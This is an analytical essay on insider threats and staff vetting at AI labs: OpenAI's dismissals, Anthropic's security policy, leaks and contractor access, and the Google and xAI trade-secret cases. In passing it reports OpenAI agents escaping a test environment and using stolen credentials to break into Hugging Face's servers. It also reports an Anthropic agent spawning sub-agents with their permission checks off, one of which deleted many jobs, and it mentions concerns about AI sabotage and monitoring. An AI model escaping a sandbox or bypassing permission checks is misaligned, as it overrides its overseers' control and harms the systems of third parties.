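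None of these people named headcount as a cause. City AM speculates that OpenAI "may be grappling with internal growing pains". A foreign threat common to OpenAI and Google explains the tighter screening better than OpenAI's growth does. Google reportedly tightened its screening at the same time, even though it already had well over 100,000 employees in 2024 and was growing far more slowly than OpenAI.

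The one direct link to growth concerns the staff who look for insider threats. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* relays a 2025 report by The Information that OpenAI had laid off some members of its insider risk team, which guards secrets such as model weights. OpenAI confirmed the changes and said it needed them to deal with a wider range of threats as it grew. The company may have replaced people whose skills suited a smaller organisation, which would fit the Financial Times's report that it was expanding its security staff "aggressively". Even so, new investigators would need time to learn what behaviour is normal at OpenAI.

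Growth could also have made OpenAI's open habits more dangerous, even if nobody named it as a reason for restricting access. Suppose each account with access to an internal forum has a one in 1,000 chance per year of being hacked or misused by its owner. If all staff have access and the risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.999ⁿ for *n* accounts, or about 31% for 375 employees and 95% for 3,000. If OpenAI confines a project to 100 people, the chance for that project is just under 10%, however many others the company hires. The true risk per account is unknown, and one flaw in the messaging software can expose every account at once, as may have happened in 2023. But a company that triples in size would still have a reason to want tenting, even if the foreign threat stayed the same.

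This evidence suggests that fear of espionage led OpenAI to act and that growth made inaction riskier, though the point about growth is an inference. The evidence doesn't show whether the enhanced vetting kept up with hiring.

### Dismissals in 2026

Two sets of dismissals in 2026 give some indication of how OpenAI now handles confidential information. Early in the year, Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told staff that the company had fired an employee for using confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)", where people bet on future events. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes WIRED's report on her message. A spokesperson, Kayla Wood, confirmed that OpenAI's policies forbid such use of confidential information, but the company did not name the employee or describe the trades.

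Such bets can damage a company even if the sums are small. When someone who knows a product's launch date bets on it, the price rises, and anyone watching the market can then guess that an insider is trading. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out that prediction markets have courted people with inside information for this "signal". Pre-employment screening could hardly have caught the problem.

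The other dismissals are much more contentious. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying an investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports a further allegation from The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

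Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a serious incident that it disclosed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent review, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. He says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, 2026).

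OpenAI's position on METR is unclear. CNA's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' information* (2026) reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. A week later, OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not published the specific violations.

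The three answered in a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking the concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model that The Information had reported on in September, and any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its commercial interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

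Wang's case bears most directly on access control. She says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her, a program manager, that access so that she could help with recruiting, and the IT department never removed it, although she asked it to once she no longer needed the access. OpenAI has not given its side in detail, and the published accounts don't establish when she opened the mailbox or what she read there. If she is right, this is a clear case of privilege creep, and recruiting helped to create it. The promise in *OpenAI for Countries* that nobody gets access without direct approval would not have helped, because OpenAI had approved her access and, by her account, failed to remove it.

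Korbak and Aschenbrenner both say they lost their jobs at OpenAI over contact with outside researchers. Neither faced a public accusation of helping a foreign state or a rival company. A lab that invites in outside evaluators has to let some employees share information that others must keep secret, so it needs to tell those employees exactly what they may share, preferably in writing. Korbak's account suggests that OpenAI had not made this clear to him, although the company may have unpublished rules.

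These dismissals offer little support for the idea that growth has produced more leakers. OpenAI is publicly known to have dismissed two people over alleged leaks in 2024, when it had about 1,000 employees, and four over leaks or misuse in 2026, when it had about 4,500. The share of staff dismissed fell from 0.2% to 0.09%, but the difference means very little with so few cases, and there may be others that never became public. No report describes how OpenAI screened any of the six before hiring them, so it is unclear whether its vetting failed.

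The former employees' complaint about security culture may matter more than the number of dismissals. Their letter described colleagues as "afraid to speak", and Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. OpenAI disputes that it fired them for these reasons, but frightened employees may still believe it did. Someone who has sent a file to the wrong person, or noticed a colleague doing so, might then decide it is too risky to tell the security team.

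## Anthropic: insider limits in its security standard and the leaks of 2026

Anthropic has published far more than OpenAI about which attackers it tries to stop, mostly in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that ties each model's protection to the harm the model could do. Anthropic is unusually frank there about insiders. It describes a group of its own staff that it does not promise to stop from stealing a model.

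### Which employees ASL-3 left out

AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of safeguards that Anthropic first applied in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. Some limit how people can use a model, particularly for help making weapons of mass destruction. The rest form a security standard against theft of the model's weights. In its policy dated 14 May 2025, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

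Those attackers included hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. State hackers counted only if they used broad, untargeted methods. The standard did not cover a state that specifically targeted Anthropic, for example by recruiting one of its staff, nor did it cover about ten non-state groups with similar resources.

In a footnote, Anthropic limited its promise about employees to guarding against "basic" insider risk, which excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had standing access to "systems that process model weights" or was allowed to request temporary access to them.

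The label "sophisticated insider" is confusing because it depends on access rather than skill. An engineer of average ability who keeps training runs going is a sophisticated insider, while a gifted hacker in the sales department is a basic one. The standard therefore left out roughly the people who had privileged access to the weights or were entitled to ask for it. Vetting matters most for these people, because Anthropic does not claim that its technical barriers would stop them.

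The size of this group is not public. Anthropic had nearly 3,000 technical staff in September 2026, according to its workforce study and prospectus. The exemption would cover about 300 people if one in ten of them could request access, and about 1,500 if half could.

### The change of 14 May 2025

Until the amendment on 14 May, the footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so Anthropic still had to be ready for an engineer who stole weights for money or for a rival. In its log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) calls the amendment "a minor revision". It announced its ASL-3 protections eight days later, on 22 May.

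The timing led critics to suspect that Anthropic had found it could not meet the old wording and had weakened it just before having to comply. No public evidence proves this. The company may have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep, and it did publish the new text with its reasons. Even so, outsiders could not check whether Anthropic complied in the days before the change.

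Anthropic gave two reasons, which it repeats in the changelog of its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first concerns chemical and biological weapons, where the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets round the safeguards, than from theft. Few employees could steal a model, so in its view they added little to the risk. The second reason concerns models that can do AI research, where Anthropic's main worry was that an AI system would sabotage the company from within, which requires no theft.

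The first argument is weaker than it looks, because a single thief could give any number of people an unguarded model by publishing the file or selling it to someone who does. The number of employees able to steal the weights affects how likely a theft is, but not how bad it would be. A growing company also may not keep that number small. The critics made a related objection to the second argument. They said a rival or a hostile state could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research, with fewer precautions than Anthropic takes.

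They also pointed out that outside hackers often work by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic's defences cannot stop an engineer with access to the weights, they may not stop a criminal group that has taken over that engineer's account, even though the standard covers criminal groups. The two cases are not quite equivalent, because controls on devices and logins make accounts harder to take over.

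Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and the essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* counts teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon among them. All three companies run Anthropic's models in their data centres, where their own staff can physically reach the machines. Replying to this kind of criticism, an Anthropic employee said their impression was that the company was well protected against such people, but added that they did not know every detail and that the judgement was not theirs to make.

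Anthropic has since changed its explanation for leaving out sophisticated insiders. In May 2025 it argued that its models did not warrant protection against them. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it wrote that stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The next report, published in August, kept the exclusion. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document on rud.is, Anthropic added that no other frontier developer meets the higher standard either. It also expects the problem to get harder, because closing off other ways of exploiting its models makes stealing the weights more attractive.

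### How Anthropic guards against its own staff

Despite the exclusion, two of the more than 100 security controls that Anthropic described when it introduced ASL-3 make it harder for an engineer with access to steal a model. One limits how fast anyone can copy data out of the systems that hold the weights. Copying out a two-terabyte model, for example, would take 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second, which would give the security team time to notice. These speeds are hypothetical, as Anthropic has not published its limits.

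The other control is two-party authorisation, which requires a second employee to approve any request for access to the weights. A thief then needs an accomplice or a colleague who approves without looking closely. Anthropic has found this kind of careless approval among employees using its coding tool, Claude Code, which asks them to review certain commands before it runs them. In February Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to disguise a harmful command. It thought the likely cause was that almost every command is harmless, so people stop being careful. Requests for the weights are rarer and more serious, but the approver still has to know what a normal one looks like, and someone who joined last month may not.

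In October 2024, Anthropic set out non-binding plans for personnel security under ASL-3. They included several levels of clearance, role-specific permissions, and research tools that would let staff work without accessing the weights. The company would plant fake model weights to catch anyone looking for real ones. It would also teach staff about insider risk, set up a formal insider threat programme that rewarded people for reporting concerns, and build a security team with expertise in insider risk. By February 2026, the security team was monitoring servers and employees' devices with systems meant to catch both outside attackers and malicious insiders.

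The 2024 plan does not include background checks. It covers what staff can access and how the company monitors them, but not how it vets them before they join. Anthropic may well carry out such checks anyway, since most large American employers do.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or something close to it. That meant 47 to 94 people at the end of 2024, when it had 940 employees, and means 265 to 530 now that it has 5,300. Even if the share had fallen from 10% to 5%, Anthropic would have had to add at least 170 security staff in 21 months to stay within the range.

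Anthropic also interviews candidates about their values. This may help a company choose people who care about its mission, but it is not a security check. The candidate supplies all the evidence, and anyone can prepare by reading the company's published beliefs. The interviewer does not learn whether the candidate's name is real, why they left their last job or how much money they owe. Strong convictions may even lead an employee to leak something the company is hiding, if they come to believe that the public ought to know it.

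### What the current policy promises

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps that division. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so sophisticated insiders remain outside their scope.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry contain much stronger language on insiders. The company believes that once AI systems can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that "even malicious employees" with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to bind everyone, including the chief executive. Besides theft, this covers an employee who secretly alters a model or uses an internal version with fewer restrictions.

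Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone, because a developer that paused to put such controls in place might fall behind less careful ones. But if it has such a model, or is about to, and no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make the argument. A company in a tight race would rarely meet those conditions.

Anthropic does plan to monitor its own insiders more closely. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims by 1 January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". It describes such targets as public goals, not hard commitments. A broader effort to harden its internal systems is due by 1 July 2027. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so they could reach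 that threshold before the hardening is complete.

The August report, as recounted by rud.is, describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very probably have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still does not cover every employee on sensitive clusters. The employee seems to have been careless at most, but a malicious one could have exploited the same gap.

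Anthropic has cited its growth as a reason to restrict access to its Risk Reports. It used to share unredacted reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Since July it has promised only to share them with at least 200 employees, a minimum equal to less than 4% of its staff in September. Anthropic said some of the information was sensitive enough to need tighter compartmentalisation, "especially in light of the company's ongoing growth".

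The prospectus is a less useful guide to such concerns. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, directs investors to a section on risk factors. Companies list almost anything that could harm the business in these sections, partly because investors find it harder to sue over a risk they were told about. General warnings about rapid growth, disloyal employees or theft are therefore routine, and only specifics, such as a past incident or a number, would be good evidence of a problem. Outsiders may learn more from the listing itself, because a listed American company has to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

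### The March leaks

Anthropic's best-known leaks of 2026 resulted from carelessness. In late March, a misconfigured content management system, the software for preparing and publishing web pages, left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public. Shazhaev (2026) reports in *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* that five days later, a routine update to Claude Code mistakenly included the tool's full source code, and developers copied about 512,000 lines of it within hours.

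Journalists revealed the first leak. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026), a short article on an investment site, reports that Fortune learned from the exposed material that Anthropic had an unannounced model called Mythos. Miller says the source code was exposed for about three hours. Anthropic could withdraw the update, but not the copies made in that time. In the same week, a copyright takedown request reached more than 8,000 code repositories instead of 96, a mistake Anthropic later corrected. Neither writer identifies the employees responsible for the leaks or describes what Anthropic changed after the leaks.

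Anthropic itself leaked the software around its model, which manages the model's memory, gives it tools and coordinates its work. The leaked code did not include model weights, but a competitor would have been glad to get it from a disloyal engineer.

No background check could have prevented either leak, because identity checks and criminal record searches do not predict who will choose the wrong setting. Shazhaev proposes requiring several people to sign off before anything goes to a public registry, which would have had a better chance of preventing the leaks. Anthropic already had a rule of this kind for its model weights. The leaks suggest that it protected material it ranked lower much less strictly, including plans and code that rivals wanted.

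Shazhaev blames the leaks on how fast AI companies have built their infrastructure and doesn't mention hiring. He also uses the episode to promote "Fortress Compute", his own approach to building data infrastructure, and offers no inside knowledge of Anthropic.

Growth may still have contributed, for example if the person who prepared the update was new and nobody had shown them the release procedure. But even learning that a newcomer made the mistake would prove little. Probably more than half of Anthropic's staff in March had joined since the end of 2024, so newcomers would have made most of the mistakes even if they were no more careless than anyone else. Showing that fast hiring was to blame would require a comparison of error rates for new and longer-serving staff, or evidence that Anthropic had cut back its training or release checks because too many people were arriving.

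### Unauthorised use of Mythos

The third incident did involve someone abusing their access. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Miller reports that a small group who met in a private online chat were using it the same day.

One member of the group was an insider who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, not for Anthropic itself, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026). The group found the model by combining this person's access with information from a data breach at Mercor, a recruiting and training start-up. Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes the basic claim credible. The source's statement that the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity purposes is harder to verify.

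Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web (2026) reported that the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor. One security expert told Fortune that if a random chat group could get in, China already had, but this is a guess and no published evidence supports it.

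Anthropic's August report very probably gives a fuller account of the same incident, although the published summaries do not make the connection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, after an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that several workers at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to reach models they had not been assigned. Mythos Preview was one of the models they could reach, for about two weeks, which matches the time between its announcement and the Bloomberg report. The accounts differ on what kind of contractor was involved and how the access worked, so there may have been two incidents.

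Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data. But detection was poor, because contractors had used one of the company's most closely guarded models for two weeks and Anthropic found out only when somebody told it. Miller reports that the group used accounts shared among authorised contractors. If that is right, it would help explain the delay, since software can hardly detect one person's odd behaviour when several people use the same account.

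Vetting had a better chance of working here than in March, because someone knowingly broke the rules, but the chance was still not a good one. The people involved seem to have been curious about a famous new model, and curiosity does not show up in a criminal record or an employment history. A careful interviewer might have asked about online communities, but membership of a chat group is no reason to reject a contractor. Compartmentalisation would have been more reliable, because contractors hired to work with one model did not need access to Mythos.

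No source links the incident to Anthropic's hiring. But the company was expanding its use of outside firms as well as its staff, and each vendor adds people Anthropic did not choose.

### Fifty thousand people vetted by someone else

Anthropic's clearest admission of weak vetting in its public documents concerns those vendors. AI companies pay many people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use the judgements in training. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people did this for Anthropic through vendors, and only the vendors had vetted them. That is nearly ten times Anthropic's whole staff in September 2026.

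The filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons were not running on the platforms these people used. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging of anything they would have caught. Most of the 50,000 could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and they produced about 133 million exchanges in eleven months.

Anthropic acknowledged in August that many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", referring to the less demanding of its two categories of chemical and biological threat. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 a CB-1 actor could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. A role testing the models for dangerous behaviour would have given them an innocent reason to ask about weapons.

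After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models search the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the tests chosen at random, and found a handful with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, though it depends on the model having flagged the right conversations, and a malicious contractor would have been hardest to spot among the safety tests. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

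The company had not treated these platforms as a source of risk in its February report, and it has since raised its assessment of the danger its models posed at that time from very low to low. The ASL-3 footnote has a similar gap because it classifies insiders by their access to the weights, so someone who only chats with a model is a basic insider. But a person who wants help with a weapon doesn't need the weights if an unfiltered model will answer their questions.

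Anthropic could not easily have vetted all these people itself. A screening team that cleared 60 files a week would need 16 years to clear 50,000. Anthropic could set a minimum standard for vendors and check a sample of their files, but neither The Next Web nor rud.is reports that it has begun doing either. It would be easier to ensure that people who haven't been properly vetted can reach only a filtered model, and to test regularly that the filters are on.

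## Google and xAI: two engineers accused of taking secrets

The public record is fuller for two engineers at other AI developers because their accusers had to set out their claims in court filings. Google was already a very large company with an elaborate security operation when it hired Linwei Ding. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, but a judge later overturned the espionage part of the verdict. Xuechen Li worked for xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. xAI sued him in August 2025, and its claims remain allegations.

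### Ding's first three years at Google

Ding looked like an ordinary hire on paper. The Wire China, a news magazine that followed his trial, reports that he finished college in Dalian in 2010, moved to California at 23 and took a master's degree at the University of Southern California. He then worked for Marvell and Cadence, two leading American chip design firms. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he signed Google's employment agreement on 20 February 2019 and started on 13 May. Google therefore had almost 12 weeks to check him before his first day.

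Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022, three years and eight days after he started at Google, and continued at intervals until 2 May 2023. When prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, they counted more than 500 files (US Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). By the trial, the count had risen to 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

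These documents described how Google builds and runs the data centres that train its AI models. They covered the design of its own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a specialised network card. The charges did not concern model weights. Ding wrote software for these data centres, so Google had authorised him to see such material, including the most sensitive documents, which it restricted to employees whose work related to them.

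Ding's first reported contact with a recruiter in China came in August 2020, 15 months after he joined Google. Between 2021 and early 2022, the recruiter introduced him to six Chinese companies, with little success. As far as anyone has shown, a perfect background check in 2019 would have found a real degree, real employers, no hidden business and Chinese citizenship, which many engineers who never steal anything also hold. Ding fits the pattern Martin and Mercer describe, in which most known insiders turn against their employer after joining.

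### Two jobs he did not disclose

In May 2022, the month he first copied files, Ding had a video call with the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, an early-stage company. In June, the company offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. He spent almost five months in China from late October and helped Rongshu look for investors while he was still employed by Google.

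Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for managing large clusters of AI chips. By 30 May he was acting as its chief executive. His agreement with Google forbade outside work directly related to Google's business, but he did not tell Google about either company.

Continuous vetting might have exposed Ding. Prosecutors said in the first indictment that potential investors had heard he owned 20% of Rongshu. If he did, and the company had registered his stake, a search of Chinese company records might have found it. His link to Zhisuan was easier to find, but only later. The Wire China reports that Ding incorporated it in October 2023, and that the start-up programme MiraclePlus published his biography, including his work at Google, in late November. A repeat check then could have revealed his second career about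 a month before Google learned of it, but he had finished most of the copying in May.

MiraclePlus did some vetting of its own, asking Ding for two professional references. Prosecutors said he named a Google vice-president he had never met and gave an email address he had created himself. When someone at MiraclePlus wrote to the address to arrange a call, the account's owner agreed, and the next day Ding downloaded a program that disguises voices. It is unclear whether the call took place. MiraclePlus would have avoided this trick if it had found the vice-president's contact details independently, as NPSA advises.

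### How Google caught him

Google's monitoring detected Ding's uploads once, but the investigation that followed produced no results. On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google's security team noticed 66 files. Some contained information about employees, so the team suspected he meant to change jobs and take colleagues with him.

Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, interviewed Ding by video on 8 December. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. It was one in the morning in China at the time. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed any confidential Google information. Fuller then closed the case.

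On the same day, an intern scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his Google building, because he had asked her to make it look as if he was there. She had done the same on 4 and 6 December. Google had an automatic warning for mismatches between where someone used their badge and where their computer was, but according to The Wire China, Google failed to flag this one. If Fuller had compared the two records before the interview, he could have asked about a mismatch that Ding would have struggled to explain.

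The intern testified that it was not uncommon for colleagues to scan each other's badges after Google tightened its office attendance rules in 2023. Google used the same scans to enforce attendance and detect intruders, so employees who only wanted to work from home had a reason to falsify a security record. It is also hard for an intern to refuse a senior colleague a favour.

The signed statement did little to protect Google. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that prosecutors presented evidence at trial that Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so the download came after he had declared that no copies were left. On 8 December, Google could have found the earlier uploads in its logs, but nobody searched back that far until the end of the month.

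His resignation did not prompt Google to reopen the case either, although he had been under investigation less than three weeks earlier. Two days after resigning, he still had a working account and tried to open a series of internal documents, some of which Google's systems blocked. That night, someone outside the company told Google that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, and the security team suspended his network access within an hour.

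Ding still had his laptop. The next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from the laptop before Google locked it remotely. Security staff collected his laptop and phone on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, one day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

### Why the software missed the copying

Matt Linton, a member of the Google team that investigated Ding, testified that Ding had copied documents in a way that removed contextual information, such as who had written them. Google's software relied on this information to recognise sensitive material. The software also had to search through the roughly six million uploads and downloads it recorded from company devices every day. If traffic was similar throughout the period, and each of the 1,255 documents counted as one upload, Ding's copying accounted for about one in 1.7 million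 recorded events.

Ding stands out much more if the uploads are counted by person. He transferred 129 files on the first day and almost 600 within about three months. A tool that added up what each employee sent to private accounts might have flagged him without analyzing the contents of the files, but it would also have flagged people saving family photographs from a work laptop.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". He was speaking with hindsight, but much in the trial record supports him. Google had trained its staff, restricted documents, recorded almost everything and employed professional investigators. It still took 19 months to discover the first uploads, and it found them only because of a tip.

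### The courts upheld the theft but not the espionage

On 29 January 2026, after deliberating for about three hours, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The Justice Department said the conviction was the first on AI-related economic espionage charges.

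On 29 June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused Ding an acquittal or a new trial but postponed deciding whether the government had proved this intent, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August, he threw out all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

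The order of events troubled the judge. Ding had finished the main uploads by spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with state-controlled bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors replied that his December downloads were part of the same crime, but Chhabria said they had not put this argument to the jury. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) quotes him as calling the case a "rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without sufficient evidence.

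On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. His lawyers had argued for no more than six months, saying that Google had lost nothing and that, as the judge had found, Ding never used the documents to build a product. At trial they had described the files as personal notes, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone.

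In October, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding is appealing. That month the State Department sanctioned his business network, which comprises five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The sanctions show that the US government still regards the case as a foreign policy matter, but they do not restore the espionage convictions.

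Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That is little reassurance to anyone who designs vetting, because Ding went unnoticed for a year and a half without, as far as the court could tell, a capable spy agency behind him. In 2022 he was a dissatisfied employee applying for other jobs, so a screening programme that looked mainly for foreign agents would have been looking for the wrong thing.

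### xAI's case against Li

Li signed a confidentiality agreement with xAI on 26 February 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). xAI described him as an engineer who helped train its models, according to Legal Era's *US District Court restrains former employee of Elon Musk's xAI*. The company sued him on 28 August 2025, 18 months after he signed, so he would have taken any secrets within that time. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he copied his first file.

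xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accused Li of misappropriating trade secrets, committing fraud, breaking a California law on access to computer data, and breaching both his confidentiality agreement and a certificate for departing employees. xAI said he had taken secrets to a new job at OpenAI, including technology with features "superior to those offered by ChatGPT". xAI had an interest in describing its technology this way, and the claim would be hard to test without seeing the files.

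Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order on 2 September that barred Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). The law firm DDG writes that Li also had to hand over his personal devices and accounts for examination and could not destroy or transfer any data. It adds that the ban on generative AI work extended to other competitors and would last until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted. Li's lawyer and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

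A court grants an order like this to prevent harm while a case is pending. Lin found xAI's evidence strong enough for that purpose, but she did not decide that Li had stolen anything. She set a hearing for 7 October 2025 on whether to extend the restrictions. xAI's claims were still unproven at that stage, unlike the theft charges behind the convictions that Chhabria upheld.

None of xAI's four claims concerns how it screened Li before hiring him. If xAI's account is right, the problem arose as he prepared to leave for a competitor, so a check of his identity and work history in early 2024 could not have revealed it. The departure certificate would then have been as weak a safeguard as Ding's sworn statement, because such documents make it easier to sue someone who breaks a promise but don't recover the files.

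### xAI's suit against OpenAI

In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees, including Li, to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. Judge Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI file a revised version. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI itself had encouraged anyone to steal, or that the employees had used stolen secrets at OpenAI.

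The distinction matters because a lab may neither request nor know about files that a new hire has taken. It is also hard to prove that a company used a stolen technique, because nobody can tell from a finished AI model which ideas its engineers borrowed, and two good teams may reach the same solution independently. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes how a court dealt with a similar problem in 2019, when the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive of founding a rival with its source code. WeRide could not yet inspect the rival's code, so it relied on an expert who argued that the rival could not have developed its system independently. That argument works best against a new company with suspiciously mature technology. It would be much harder to use against OpenAI, which had thousands of employees and was building language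 models years before xAI existed.

### Hiring checks, monitoring and exit controls

Monitoring had the best chance of limiting what Ding took, because he copied files for almost a year. An exit review of his last 30 days when he resigned would have found the 66 files from December, but not the much larger collection he had finished uploading almost eight months earlier. Google would have had to look back at least a year and a half to find all of it. If xAI's allegations are true, a review of Li's recent activity would have been more useful, because he was leaving for a direct competitor.

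Two cases are not enough to conclude that Google's size made it careless or that xAI's youth made it vulnerable. Both came to light because somebody noticed something and the employer went to the authorities or to court, whereas other companies may settle such matters quietly or never find out. Nobody outside Google and xAI knows what share of thefts each company detects. If Google detected half and xAI one in ten, a single proven case at each would suggest two thefts at Google and ten at xAI. With the rates reversed, it would suggest ten at Google and two at xAI.

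The Ding case shows that such a theft can happen without rapid hiring. Google had weeks to screen him, and he had been there for three years. Neither case would show whether rapid growth makes theft more frequent, even if xAI proved every claim against Li.

### When rivals hire from one another

Growth more directly affects how often people with valuable knowledge change employers. Labs often hire experienced researchers from one another, so a hiring boom at one lab leads to departures at others. If one in ten of the 3,500 people that OpenAI reportedly planned to add in 2026 came from other frontier labs, those labs would lose 350 people in about 40 weeks, or roughly nine a week, and would need to review what each person had recently copied. Several labs could manage nine reviews a week between them. But a lab that reviewed only people who admitted they were joining a competitor would have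 missed Ding, who told Google he had no other job.

The problem is older than the current hiring boom. In 2020 a judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski to 18 months in prison for taking a trade secret from Google's self-driving car project before he went to Uber, according to the US Department of Justice. A presidential pardon later spared him from serving the sentence. More companies now compete for the same small group of specialists, so someone who has seen a rival's latest training methods is worth more to each of them and has more offers.

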